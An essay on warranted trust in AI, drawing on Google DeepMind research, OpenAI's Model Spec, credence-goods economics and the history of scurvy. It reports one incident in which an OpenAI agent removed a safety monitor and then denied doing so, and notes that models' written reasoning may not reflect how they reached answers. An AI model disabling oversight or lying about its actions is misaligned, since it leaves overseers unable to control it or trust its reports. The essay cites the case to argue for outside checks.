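# Warranted trust as the standard for a healthy epistemic ecosystem around AI

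## What warranted trust in AI means

Warranted trust is trust in a reliable source, based on evidence of its reliability. Philosophers developed ideas like this about human witnesses and experts, and some writers on AI now apply them to chatbots and AI agents. These writers use warranted trust as a standard for a healthy epistemic ecosystem. An epistemic ecosystem is the people, institutions and machines through which a society produces, checks and passes on knowledge. People can meet this standard and still depend on AI, as long as they trust it as much as it deserves.

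A woman who takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, asks an AI whether she can take ibuprofen for a sore knee. The AI says no, because taking the two drugs together raises the risk of serious bleeding, and suggests that she ask about paracetamol instead. The answer is right, but the pharmacy has closed and nobody in the house knows any pharmacology. If the AI had told her just as confidently that ibuprofen was fine, she would have had no way to tell that it was wrong.

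Reliance and trust are easy to confuse here. Reliance is acting on what a source says, whatever one thinks of the source, while trust is accepting what it says without checking, because one expects it to be right. If the woman doubts the answer but leaves the ibuprofen in the cupboard anyway, since she can put up with a night of knee pain, she relies on the AI without trusting it. If she accepts the answer and stops wondering, she trusts it. Figures on how many people use AI for medical questions therefore measure something closer to reliance, and don't show how much those people believe the answers.

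She is epistemically dependent, meaning that she has to take something on another's word because she cannot establish it herself. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) borrow this idea from the philosopher John Hardwig in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, a paper from Google DeepMind and Google Research. Nobody has the time, ability or means to master every subject, so everybody depends on scientists, journalists and other experts. This dependence is not a defect. Even the woman's own doctor depends on trial statisticians she has never met. An AI might even reduce some of people's dependence on human experts. Marchal and colleagues imagine an agent that sits in on a consultation with a physician or financial broker, explains the jargon, looks for conflicts of interest and suggests questions to ask.

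Trust in AI is warranted if it meets the same conditions as sensible trust in doctors and encyclopedias. Most patients cannot check a diagnosis and most readers cannot check an encyclopedia article on enzymes, but few people would call them foolish for accepting either. Their trust seems sensible because other people can check, and because medicine and encyclopedias have ways of correcting the errors those people find.

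### Reliability and responsiveness

The standard has two requirements, and one can be met without the other. The AI must be reliable, and trust in it must be responsive, meaning that trust would fall if the AI became less reliable and rise if it became more so.

Whether an AI counts as reliable depends on the kind of question and on how much harm an error would do. An AI might be right 99 times in 100 about common pairs of drugs and 80 times in 100 about rare ones, and a single overall score would hide the gap. There is also no natural point at which a source becomes reliable enough. Marchal and colleagues want the public to help set that point by deciding what level of factual error rules out autonomous use in fields such as medicine and law.

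Responsiveness is harder to see because it concerns what would happen if things were different, but it still follows from the definition of warranted trust. If what persuades the woman really shows that the AI is reliable, a less reliable AI would have lacked it. Fluent prose doesn't meet this condition because, as Marchal and colleagues point out, language models can produce logical and authoritative-sounding text even while hallucinating, or stating falsehoods. A record of recent tests by pharmacologists does meet it, at least until the company changes the model and the record goes out of date.

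Suppose two towns, Alder and Birch, use the same AI for questions about drugs, and 99 of every 100 answers are right. In Alder, a pharmacist reads a random sample of 50 answers each week. She catches every error in the sample and warns the town if she finds three or more. In Birch, nobody checks the answers, and people trust the AI because it always sounds sure. For now, people in both towns trust the AI equally and get equally good advice.

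Then the company updates the AI, and accuracy on drug questions drops to 90 in 100. The pharmacist in Alder used to find an error every other week, on average, and now she can expect five a week. Her chance of issuing a warning in any given week rises from a little over 1%, when the warning would have been false, to about 89%, when it would be true. People in Alder recalibrate, meaning that they change how much they trust the AI in light of new evidence about its reliability. Trust in Birch stays the same. It was already unresponsive to evidence before the update, so the fault was there even while everybody in town was getting excellent advice.

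The other residents of Alder don't need to know any more pharmacology than the residents of Birch. One checker, a person with enough expertise to tell right from wrong AI answers in a field, makes everyone's trust responsive to the AI's reliability. She provides an outside check, which is evidence about the AI's reliability that does not depend on that AI or on systems likely to share its errors. Trust can therefore be warranted even when almost nobody knows the subject, which makes the comparison with doctors and encyclopedias attractive.

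The pharmacist's expertise is also the weak spot. If the AI stays at 90 in 100 but she notices only one in five of its errors instead of all of them, her chance of issuing a warning in a given week drops from 89% to about 8%. She could recover some of this by warning the town at a lower count, but she would also raise more false alarms. She may have lost the skill because she stopped using it, or she may have retired and been succeeded by someone who never acquired it because an AI did the work throughout his training. Both count as deskilling. The figures are only illustrative, but the mechanism is general. When expertise declines, trust in the AI stops being responsive, even if the AI remains as reliable as it was. Whether the standard can survive depends on how far expertise declines and whether anything can substitute for the pharmacist.

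Responsiveness matters even if the AI never gets worse. The people of Birch came to no harm before the update, but they had no evidence that the AI was still as reliable as it had been, and they would have felt just as confident if it weren't. They would also miss improvements. If a later update raised the AI's score from 90 right answers in 100 to 99.9, nobody in Birch could say that it now deserved more trust.

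### What OpenAI's Model Spec asks of the model

Some AI companies publish specifications that set out how they want their models to behave. OpenAI's Model Spec, in its version of 27 October 2025, says that the model should understand that "trust is earned" and describes at length conduct that would earn it (OpenAI, 2025).

Truth-seeking is part of that conduct. Under the 2025 text, the model must never steer users toward an agenda of its own by manipulating them, hiding relevant facts or emphasizing facts selectively. OpenAI's stated reason is that forming opinions is a core part of human autonomy. The model also should not flatter users, and the factual content of its answers should stay the same however a question is phrased. This last rule matters for warrant because an answer that shifts toward what the user already thinks carries less information about the world, and the user can't tell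 whether the AI is right from the fact that it agrees with them.

OpenAI's rule of thumb is that the model should communicate uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, affect what the user does, and more explicitly where a mistake could do serious harm. OpenAI ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. By default, the model should hedge in ordinary language ("I think", "it might be") rather than in percentages. In one worked example, which is close to the woman's case, a user sends a blurry photograph of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for. The model should explain that the label is illegible and ask for the name of the medication. It would break the rule by guessing that the pill looks like ibuprofen or by flatly refusing to help.

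Well-placed hedges would let users adjust their trust from one answer to the next, trusting plain answers more and hedged answers less. But a hedge is the AI's own report on itself, so it is not an outside check. If an update damaged both the model's knowledge of drug interactions and its ability to recognize its own limits, the hedges would disappear just when users needed them. Marchal and colleagues report that models often have an inaccurate picture of where their knowledge ends and tend toward overconfidence. Most of the studies they cite for this are from 2020 to 2023, several generations of models ago, so they are poor evidence of how large the problem is now. A more recent case involves a model's account of its actions rather than its knowledge. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, recalls OpenAI's disclosure in October 2026 that one of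 its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. We can't infer much from one incident about how often such denials occur, but it shows why an AI's account of itself cannot be the only evidence about it.

Under the 2025 text, the model should give users information on medical, legal and financial matters but leave definitive advice to licensed professionals, with a short disclaimer or a recommendation to see one. If a user gets dizzy on standing up, the model may explain that the usual cause is a sudden drop in blood pressure, but it should not simply announce a diagnosis, and it should add that severe or frequent symptoms call for a doctor. OpenAI adds that its chatbot, ChatGPT, carries a general notice asking users to check important facts, and that users should not rely solely on the model in situations like these.

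This advice is sound as long as there is a doctor who would catch the AI's mistake. It depends on expertise that the specification does nothing to produce. If the doctor asks the same AI and repeats its answer, the patient doesn't get an independent second opinion.

Some of these rules are also easier to override than others. OpenAI gives each instruction a level of authority, from "root" rules that nobody outside the company can override down to "guidelines" that context alone can override. The passage on uncertainty is a guideline. The rule on professional advice has developer-level authority, so firms that build products on OpenAI's models can explicitly switch it off. Explicit instructions can override even the default rule against lying. So the model in a drug-information app may be following instructions quite different from the published defaults, and the person using it may have no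 way to find out.

OpenAI said in 2025 that a model should help users find their own way in the wider world and not make their decisions for them. If a user asks whether to break up with a partner, the model should help the user think about what has changed rather than answer yes or no. It should also assume by default that people's long-term goals include learning, self-improvement and truth-seeking.

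A year later, OpenAI gave this strand more prominence by making human agency one of the five values that group the guidance in its revised Model Spec. The others are faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, and care. OpenAI argued in its announcement of 29 October 2026, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, that smarter models taking more consequential actions need to understand human intentions and values so that they can use good judgment when instructions don't cover a situation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), facilitating human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Honesty covers what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Care includes doing work that people can rely on.

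It is unclear how much the new version of OpenAI's Model Spec changes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared it with the previous version and found the two similar in philosophy and in practice. He quotes the passage that most clearly shows what the new version means by agency. OpenAI writes that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment". The model may point out overlooked consequences and help the user reflect, for instance before they send an angry email, but it may not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made.

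Agency in that passage mainly means authority over one's own choices, which a person can have without being at all able to judge the information behind them. The woman with the sore knee decides for herself about the ibuprofen, but she still cannot tell a good answer from a bad one. The phrase about people's ability to *understand* goes further, and Marchal and colleagues describe what this might involve: an AI that supports a person's reasoning without replacing it. For example, it might ask a user what she thinks of the structure of her notes, if she wants that, rather than offer unasked to turn them into a finished essay. They concede that users may find this unhelpful or pedantic. Even where it works, it makes individuals only somewhat better informed, and many such patients together still lack a pharmacist's expertise.

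A specification cannot ensure that trust is responsive, however it is redrafted, because it governs what a model does, while responsiveness depends on what people and institutions would do if the model got worse. OpenAI accepted in 2025 that changes in model behavior cannot deal with every risk from AI. According to Newsroom America's report on the 2026 revision, the company also acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the specification. The specification is therefore better evidence of OpenAI's aims than of its models' reliability.

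### Competence, falsifiability and virtue

Marchal and colleagues ask what an AI would have to be like to deserve trust, and then what would have to be in place around it. They focus on the "epistemic AI agent", a system that pursues goals, such as finding things out, without sustained human input, and whose actions change the information environment. An AI that runs its own experiments or curates an archive would count. They consider such a system trustworthy if it has three properties.

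Warranted trust first requires competence. An agent should pass agreed thresholds in a field before wide deployment, including on tests that human experts supervise. It should distinguish between established fact, inference, opinion and speculation, and be able to explain why a dispute exists. Since facts go out of date, it should also be tested on whether it keeps up with changes and revises everything that depends on them. An agent that learns of a new pope, for example, should revise what it says about the views of the Catholic Church. Because agents increasingly take information from other agents, they should also be able to assess how trustworthy those agents are.

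Falsifiability requires an agent to make claims in a form that would allow someone to prove them wrong. On request, the agent should supply an audit trail showing the evidence and tools it used, how it weighed conflicting findings, and the conditions under which its conclusion would no longer hold. This audit trail is comparable to the methods section of a scientific paper.

The remaining property is epistemically virtuous behavior: truthfulness, honesty about the limits of one's knowledge, and a disposition to revise beliefs to make them more accurate. For this purpose, it does not matter whether the AI has an inner life. If it reliably behaves as an honest and careful person would, its behavior serves the same function as honesty and care do in a person.

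Competence is the same as the reliability demand, and most of the virtues serve that demand too. Falsifiability is the part of the framework closest to responsiveness, because an audit trail gives a checker something to examine. But for the woman at home, a list of pharmacological studies with weights attached is one more thing she cannot assess, and it may do harm. Marchal and colleagues cite research in which people faced with complex explanations either ignored them or relied on the system too much, because having an explanation gave them confidence. Trust that rises with any explanation, good or bad, is unresponsive in the same way as trust in fluent prose. Marchal and colleagues add that the reasoning a model writes out may be a plausible account of an answer it reached in some other way. They hope that interpretability research, which tries to trace the computations inside a model,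 will one day let auditors check the real process, but they do not promise that it will work on the largest models.

They do not think the three properties are sufficient. They argue that trustworthiness also comes partly from the system around an agent, just as peer review and penalties for dishonesty help make human experts credible. They propose support for human experts as part of that system. The dangers they list include a future in which people depend entirely on AI for expertise in fields they can largely no longer understand, and human review of AI work has become obsolete.

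Experts can test an AI by comparing its answers with theirs, as long as they know the right answers. If AI comes to outperform human knowledge in an important area, or produces knowledge that nobody had before, experts will have no reliable answers to compare against. Marchal and colleagues suggest that evaluation would then have to shift from the accuracy of outputs to qualities of the process: whether the reasoning is plausible and internally consistent, and whether its claims are testable.

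These qualities are not equally useful. Suppose an AI warns of an interaction between two drugs that no pharmacologist has ever described. Its reasoning may be consistent but rest on a false premise. Experts judge plausibility by what they already believe, so even a good expert might find the warning implausible when it is true. Testability is more useful. If the AI predicts that patients on both drugs will show a certain change in clotting time, a clinic can measure clotting times without following the AI's reasoning. But somebody still has to understand the prediction well enough to design the measurement and recognize a result that would count against it.

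## How doctors and encyclopedias earn trust from people who cannot check them

A patient who gets a filling usually can't tell, even years later, whether she needed it. If the tooth never hurts, the filling may have saved it, or the tooth may have been sound all along. Economists call services like this credence goods, a term Darby and Karni introduced in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973). A shopper can judge a coat before buying it and a bottle of wine after drinking it, but the buyer of a credence good may never find out whether it was the right one.

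Sellers can exploit customers who cannot check their work. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) distinguishes three ways they do this: undertreatment, where the customer gets too little to fix the problem; overtreatment, where she gets an expensive remedy although a cheap one would do; and overcharging, where she gets the cheap remedy but pays for the expensive one. Customers are most likely to notice undertreatment, because the problem remains, as when a car still won't start after a repair. If the mechanic replaces an engine that only needed adjusting, the car runs well and the driver has no reason to complain.

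Some errors in an AI's advice can likewise be harder to discover than others. If it wrongly tells the woman on warfarin that ibuprofen is safe, she may bleed, and somebody may work out why. But if it wrongly warns her off a harmless painkiller, she spends a night with a sore knee and never learns the warning was wrong.

Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that a market can keep experts honest under certain conditions. One is that customers can either verify which treatment they received or rely on a liability rule that protects them from a cheap treatment that doesn't work. The model covers only honesty, and leaves out differences in experts' ability to diagnose because these are not peculiar to credence goods. It therefore doesn't address the mistakes of honest experts, which will continue until somebody else can detect them.

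### Who checks doctors

Medical licensing relies on examiners who know enough medicine to set the questions and recognize good answers, so the patient only has to trust the certificate. The certificate is evidence of what the doctor knew on the day of the exam, which may be decades ago, but not of the doctor's effort. *Health Services as Credence Goods* (Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel, 2017) describes a large study in India in which Das and colleagues sent test patients to public and private providers. The private providers lacked medical qualifications but diagnosed and treated about as well as the public ones because they tried harder. Neither group did well, and 70% of providers gave an unnecessary treatment.

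Checking a treatment with a clinical trial takes less theory than one might expect. In May 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind took twelve sailors with scurvy, as alike as he could find, and kept them in one place on the same diet. He gave each pair a different treatment: cider, elixir of vitriol, vinegar, seawater, a paste of garlic and mustard seed, or two oranges and a lemon a day. The fruit ran out after six days, but by then one of the men eating it was fit for duty and the other was well enough to nurse the rest. Harriette Chick, a nutrition scientist who also studied scurvy, quotes Lind's account in *Early Investigations of Scurvy and the Antiscorbutic Vitamin* (1953).

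Ulrich Tröhler points out in *James Lind and scurvy* (2003), a commentary for the James Lind Library, that Lind gave no reason for choosing these six treatments. Lind still had to recognize scurvy, keep other conditions equal and judge who had recovered. He also had to turn the result into a remedy that would keep at sea, but he made a mistake in recommending that the juice be evaporated into a concentrate over several hours in nearly boiling water. The heat destroyed much of what made the juice work, so later observers saw no benefit from the concentrate.

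The navy adopted lemon juice only in 1795, 42 years after Lind published his results. Tröhler gives much of the credit to audit, the routine comparison of treatments with recorded results, which naval physicians had begun to apply to whole fleets. Once the juice was in use, anyone could see the change in the figures. According to Chick, the naval hospital at Haslar admitted 1,457 scurvy patients in 1780 and two from 1806 to 1810. Tröhler repeats a story that the First Lord of the Admiralty visited in 1797, asked to see a case of scurvy, and found that the hospital had none. A politician could check that much himself, but he still relied on physicians to recognize scurvy, since a hospital that mistook it for something else could also have told him it had no cases.

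Liability works only if the patient notices harm and suspects the treatment caused it. The liability rule Dulleck and Kerschbamer describe covers treatment too weak to work, so it does not deter a dentist from treating a healthy tooth. A judge who has never studied medicine also has to ask a doctor whether the defendant acted competently.

### One patient, 180 dentists

Gottschalk and colleagues measured how well these safeguards protect a patient in one wealthy, well-regulated place. They recruited a man in his twenties with a patch of decay between two teeth. Four reference dentists examined him separately and agreed that the decay had not gone past the enamel. Under the Swiss Dental Association's binding guidelines, he therefore needed no filling, only careful brushing and a check-up in a year.

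In 2016, researchers sent a test patient to 180 licensed dentists drawn at random from the 865 in the canton of Zurich. He brought the same X-ray to each and asked for a diagnosis, a recommendation and a cost estimate. Fifty of the dentists, or 28%, recommended at least one filling, and some recommended as many as six. Between them, these fifty dentists proposed filling 13 different teeth, and their estimates averaged 535 Swiss francs.

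Dentists with more free time were more likely to recommend fillings. Those who did could offer an appointment within 6.2 working days on average, compared with 9.8 for the others. In theory, price competition could remove the temptation to overtreat by making every treatment equally profitable, but Gottschalk and colleagues don't think this is feasible. They also cannot rule out that some of the 50 dentists sincerely misread the X-ray, though the reference dentists thought the case left little room for error. The distinction hardly matters to the patient, who would get the same unneeded filling either way.

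Nobody could have measured overtreatment without expert judgement. Without the reference dentists and the guidelines, the experiment would show only that 50 dentists said one thing and 130 another. The majority happened to be right, but counting votes could not have established that. The reference dentists also had to check the man's mouth again after 30, 60, 120 and 180 visits, in case the decay had spread and the right answer had changed.

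A second opinion would often have helped. If each dentist has an independent 28% chance of recommending a needless filling, the chance that two in a row do so is about 8%. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that a second visit, at 93 francs for the diagnosis, would pay for itself if the patient initially had less than a 47% chance of needing a filling. The calculation assumes that the dentists' errors are independent and that no dentist ever misses a tooth that needs filling, so a single "no" is always correct. A second opinion would not catch a mistake that all dentists had learned from the same textbook.

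The prospect of another opinion had much less effect. On half of his visits, the man mentioned that he had uploaded his X-ray to a website where dentists give free advice and was waiting for a reply. These dentists recommended fillings 27% of the time, against 29% for the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A similar hint worked in experiments by Currie and colleagues, cited by Gottschalk and colleagues, in which test patients with flu-like symptoms visited Chinese hospitals. When the patients showed that they knew about the misuse of antibiotics, the share who got a prescription fell from 64% to 39%. A layperson can quickly learn that antibiotics are the wrong treatment for flu, which is true for every patient, but it takes training to see whether decay has gone through the enamel of a particular tooth.

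The patient could see one useful clue, which was whether the practice displayed its price level. Swiss practices must do so, but only 39% of these did, and the dentists who complied were about 16 percentage points less likely to recommend a needless filling. Patients could look for the price list without knowing anything about teeth, but they would know to look for it only because somebody had first compared dentists' recommendations with expert judgement.

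### Who checks an encyclopedia

Readers of an encyclopedia depend on three checks. They or others can follow its cited sources, users can revise it if it allows revision, and experts can review it. All three were at issue in a dispute that began in December 2005, when the journal Nature published *Internet encyclopaedias go head to head* by Jim Giles. Wikipedia was then four years old, and many people doubted that unpaid volunteers could match the professionals at Encyclopædia Britannica.

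Nature's news staff chose topics across the sciences and sent specialists 50 pairs of articles, one from Wikipedia and one from Britannica, without telling them which was which. The staff received 42 usable reviews. The reviewers found four serious errors in each encyclopedia, such as misinterpretations of important concepts. They also found 162 smaller errors, omissions and misleading statements in Wikipedia and 123 in Britannica, or about four per Wikipedia article and three per Britannica article. The worst pair was on the chemist Dmitry Mendeleev. Michael Gordin, a historian who had written a book about him, counted 19 errors in Wikipedia and 8 in Britannica. One was the statement that Mendeleev was the 14th child in his family, when he was the 13th.

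Few readers would have caught that, however closely they read. The comparison gave them an outside check on both encyclopedias, and a reason to trust Wikipedia's science articles more than its reputation suggested and Britannica's somewhat less.

Encyclopædia Britannica's *Fatally Flawed* (2006) demanded a full retraction of Nature's comparison of Britannica with Wikipedia. Britannica objected that Nature had taken some articles from Britannica's yearbooks and one from its student encyclopedia. One reviewer, who complained of omissions, had seen only the 350-word introduction to a 6,000-word article on lipids. Another had judged a text on the aldol reaction that Nature's staff had pieced together from two articles. Nature had not verified its reviewers' claims and would not release their full reports. Britannica also objected to the headline, which described Wikipedia as coming "close", although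 Nature's own count showed that Wikipedia had a third more errors.

Nature (2006) refused to retract. It replied that it had compared what the two websites offered on each topic, using excerpts from both. It conceded that its reviewers might sometimes be wrong, but argued that their mistakes would not have favored either encyclopedia because they didn't know which one they were reading. It added that Britannica had disputed fewer than half of the reviewers' points.

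Nature's defence supports the ranking but not the size of the gap. If 40 of the complaints against each encyclopedia were baseless, the true counts would be 122 and 83, and Wikipedia would have almost 50% more errors than Britannica. Careless reviewing makes two sources look more alike than they are, even when it is perfectly fair. But Britannica left more than 60 of the complaints against it unchallenged, so its readers could still learn something from the review. Both encyclopedias corrected articles as a result.

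Two complaints in this dispute show what a reader needs for each kind of check. One reviewer thought Britannica had misspelled the Italian town of Crotone. Britannica's editors cited the US Board on Geographic Names, which prefers their spelling, and anyone can confirm this by looking up the name. Another reviewer objected to the phrase "early *Homo sapiens*" in an article on stone tools and wanted *Homo heidelbergensis* instead. Britannica answered that specialists disagree about how to classify these fossils. A reader who followed the citations would find reputable authors on both sides and would need to know some paleoanthropology to judge between them.

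Open revision makes it easy for anyone who knows better to correct an error, but it does not ensure that experts will take part. Wikipedia once carried a false suggestion that John Seigenthaler, a former assistant to Robert Kennedy, might have been involved in Kennedy's assassination. Seigenthaler exposed the error in *USA Today*, and he needed only knowledge of his own life to do so. Correcting an entry on the physics of the Sun, however, requires knowledge of physics. According to *Nature*, a solar physicist who edited that entry would have the same status as any other contributor, and users usually settled disputes by discussion. When *Nature* surveyed more than 1,000 of its own authors, fewer than 10% said they helped to update Wikipedia.

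### How the navy lost the cure for scurvy

In the second half of the nineteenth century, medicine had plenty of experts but still lost a proven cure for scurvy, as Maciej Cegłowski describes in *Scott and Scurvy* (Idle Words, 2010). In 1860 the Royal Navy began to replace Mediterranean lemons with West Indian limes, mainly to buy from British plantations. People called the juice of either fruit "lime juice". Many also believed that acid cured scurvy, and limes are more acidic than lemons.

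Lime juice is the much weaker remedy, and the navy had stored its juice in open tanks and run it through copper pipes, which destroyed most of the vitamin C. Yet hardly anyone fell ill, because steamships had shortened voyages. Scurvy takes months to develop, so most sailors were back on fresh food before they could get it. For fifteen years, the crews' good health seemed to confirm the navy's trust in its juice, which was as unresponsive as trust in the AI was in Birch.

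Then, in 1875, George Nares led an expedition to the Arctic. Within five weeks half of the men in his sledging party had scurvy, and so did some who had stayed on the ship and never missed a dose. The Admiralty held an inquiry, but according to Chick it reached no satisfactory conclusion.

Doctors did revise their views after this, but in the wrong direction. They knew that polar explorers and Arctic peoples who ate fresh meat and no vegetables stayed free of scurvy, and bacteriology had recently explained tuberculosis and cholera. Many therefore came to believe that scurvy was slow poisoning by bacterial products, called ptomaines, in badly preserved meat. *The Lime-Juice Ration* (1900), an editorial for physicians, reports an experiment in which monkeys fed from freshly opened tins stayed well, while those fed from tins left open for days developed what looked like scurvy. A third group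 got the stale meat with an apple or a banana every day, and fell ill less severely. The editorial presents this as strong but not conclusive support for the poison theory, and suggests that shorter voyages and better food may explain much of the benefit credited to lime juice.

The doubters were right about the juice that sailors were then drinking, but they were wrong to doubt lemons and greens too. Reginald Koettlitz, chief physician on Robert Falcon Scott's first Antarctic expedition, called the benefit of such foods "a delusion". Scott's medical staff therefore inspected every tin before the cook could use it, but the men still got scurvy. They recovered on fresh seal meat and some watercress that Koettlitz had grown under a skylight. Scott concluded that he couldn't trust any preserved meat. He took seal meat on his sledging journeys instead, but his men had boiled it repeatedly to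 save weight, which removed the vitamin C along with the water.

Eight years later, before his second expedition, Scott again asked doctors and experienced explorers, including Fridtjof Nansen, for advice. Idle Words reports that their advice had not changed. Scott had sought several opinions from the best-qualified people available, and a layman could hardly have done more, but his advisers agreed because they believed the same wrong theory. The ration for the march to the South Pole contained no vitamin C. Edward Evans, who led the last group that Scott sent back, developed scurvy so severe that he could not walk the final thirty miles to camp.

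By then, a way to correct the mistake already existed. In 1907 Axel Holst and Theodor Frölich, who were investigating a shipboard disease for the Norwegian government, fed guinea pigs only grain. The animals developed loose teeth, bleeding and damaged bones, much like people with scurvy, and fresh cabbage or fruit juice prevented and cured the condition. Researchers could now use guinea pigs to test whether a food worked against scurvy, without sending anyone to the Arctic.

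During the First World War, with scurvy breaking out among British troops in the Middle East, Chick and her colleagues at the Lister Institute in London refined the method. Guinea pigs fed only grain also starved, which made the results hard to interpret. The researchers added milk heated until it had no effect on scurvy, and the animals grew normally until the disease set in. They gave different groups different doses of each food to find the smallest dose that protected them. Official army and navy samples of lime juice had no measurable effect. In *The relative content of antiscorbutic principle in limes and lemons* (1918), Chick, Hume and Skelton estimated that even fresh lime juice was about a quarter as strong as lemon juice. One of their monkeys developed severe scurvy on a small daily dose of fresh lime juice and recovered on the same amount of lemon juice.

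A study of old records showed that an Arctic expedition of 1850 had carried lemon juice and stayed remarkably free of scurvy for two years, while Nares had carried lime juice and his crews developed scurvy in one winter. This correction came 58 years after the switch to limes and 43 years after Nares had shown that something was wrong. It required people who could recognize scurvy in a guinea pig and design a diet that lacked only one nutrient. According to Guly (2011), in *The understanding of scurvy during the heroic age of Antarctic exploration*, most doctors accepted by about 1920 that scurvy was a deficiency disease, and a few held out until chemists isolated vitamin C in 1932.

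### Which checks would outlast the experts

Without experts, expert review would end immediately. Licensing, liability and second opinions might continue as formalities, but examiners could only check answers against an old answer key, courts would have no competent witnesses to call, and a second doctor could add nothing to the first doctor's opinion.

Some checks would partly survive. People without medical training can still count deaths and see whether a man is fit for duty, so they could run a crude version of Lind's trial or keep a register of who followed an AI's advice and who did not. But the navy learned from Nares's expedition only that its remedy had failed, and for decades doctors drew the wrong lesson from that failure. Such counts would also miss needless fillings and false warnings.

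Anyone who can read could still follow a citation to a list of place names, and people could still correct false stories about themselves. Rules that remove a motive to cheat would also still work. Dulleck and Kerschbamer mention separating doctors from pharmacies, which stops doctors from profiting from the drugs they prescribe. Enforcing that rule requires no knowledge of pharmacology, but the rule doesn't help when a doctor or an AI is sincerely mistaken.

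Some philosophers argue that a proven record is reason enough to defer to a source, even if nobody can still check it. But somebody has to keep the record up to date, and for credence goods that takes an expert. Written guidelines would preserve some of what the experts knew, such as that decay confined to the enamel needs no filling, but Swiss patients would still need somebody to look at the X-ray and say how far the decay had gone.

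## The view that proven reliability is enough

The case for trusting an AI on its record alone begins with an argument about human experts. Hardwig (1985) gives the classic version in *Epistemic Dependence*. He believes that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car keeps stalling because of its carburetor, but he has no evidence of his own for either belief. He could gather evidence for any one of his beliefs, but life is too short to do it for all of them. If he insisted on thinking for himself about everything, his beliefs would be cruder and less tested. He concludes that "rationality sometimes consists in refusing to think for oneself".

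In Hardwig's formula, the layperson has good reasons to believe that the expert has good reasons. The woman on warfarin needs evidence that her source has evidence about bleeding, but she doesn't need to have that evidence herself. She can raise objections, but Hardwig thinks she must let the expert decide whether they are any good.

Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig describes a particle physics experiment whose published article had 99 authors. They measured 300,000 events to find 47 of the kind they wanted, and many of them didn't know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the article. If knowing a result required checking all of the work yourself, nobody would know this one, including the people who published it.

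An AI that has read every trial of warfarin could perhaps take the expert's place in this scheme. Hardwig says that a chain of deference must end with someone who has the evidence, and he doesn't consider whether that could be a machine. But he also says that people can't defer to experts if they have no way to find out who the experts are. When he wants to know whether a cardiologist is competent, he asks other physicians. Without physicians to ask, a patient needs some other reason to think that the AI is an expert.

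### Reliability without understanding

Reliabilism is the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that yields mostly true beliefs. Alvin Goldman, the philosopher who developed it in the 1970s, compares such a process to a reliable espresso machine. After making a good cup today, a reliable machine is more likely to make another tomorrow than a bad machine that got lucky. People who drink the coffee don't need to know how the machine works.

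Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, apply the theory to computer simulations, which run through far more steps than a person could follow. They argue that scientists may still believe the results if the simulation is reliable, and they offer four grounds for thinking it is. The first is that programmers can verify that the code correctly implements the mathematics, and researchers can validate its output against measurements. The second is that different models may agree. For example, two very different simulations of a flu epidemic in Italy put its peak at nearly the same time, although they differed by 5–10% on how many people would fall ill. The third is a history of what has worked and failed before, and the fourth is the knowledge of experts. Durán has since extended the account from simulations to algorithms more widely.

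The simplest form of reliabilism doesn't require people to know that the process behind their beliefs is reliable. The people of Birch, who trusted an accurate AI because it sounded sure, would count as justified. If the AI's accuracy fell far enough, they would lose their justification without noticing. Warranted trust requires more than reliability, and so do Durán and Formanek. They say that a researcher who relies on a verification method must be able to give reasons for thinking it reliable. Those reasons will rest on further methods, and Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where this chain of methods ends.

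They consider expert knowledge a weak ground on its own because it can be idiosyncratic. But the other grounds would be weaker without experts, who choose a simulation's assumptions, judge whether two models are alike in the ways that matter, and build up the history of successes and failures.

### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Hardwig calls the layperson's trust in experts blind. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, replies that novices can sometimes have good grounds for believing one expert rather than another, and lists five kinds of evidence they might use.

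One sign of expertise is performance in argument. A novice can rarely judge an expert's premises, but she can watch a debate. If one expert answers every point and the other never does, Goldman takes this as evidence that the first knows more, though he warns that a quick, smooth reply may only reflect good coaching. This evidence is useful only if the opponent is competent. If a chatbot can answer every objection the woman on warfarin thinks of, that shows, at most, that it has more knowledge than she does.

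Agreement among experts is also evidence, but experts can all make the same mistake, as Scott's advisers on scurvy did. Goldman shows that a second opinion adds evidence only if its holder is more likely to agree when the first expert is right than when the first expert is wrong. Suppose a source that is right nine times in ten tells the woman that two drugs are safe together. If she had thought they were equally likely to be safe or unsafe, she should now be 90% confident that they are safe. A second source that always copies the first leaves her at 90%, even though it is just as accurate. A source that would agree 95% of the time when the first is right, but only half the time when it is wrong, raises her confidence to about 94%. So the second source must be able to catch some of the first one's mistakes, and she needs a reason to think that it can.

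Credentials and ratings clearly depend on competent people. Goldman treats them as another form of agreement, because examiners pass candidates who have mastered what the examiners consider fundamental.

Evidence about interests and biases is easier for a novice to gather. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organizations reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A reader can find out who sponsored a report without understanding oncology. But this evidence mostly helps people decide whom to doubt. An AI with no commercial interest can still be wrong about ibuprofen, and a bias that affects a whole field is hard to see from outside.

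Goldman thinks that track records may be the novice's best evidence. In 2000, only someone with astronomical knowledge could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. Someone who knows nothing about air conditioning can see that a repair has worked. A novice who sees an expert succeed repeatedly where guessing would usually fail can infer that the expert knows something she doesn't. She can then extend some trust to people the expert trains or recommends.

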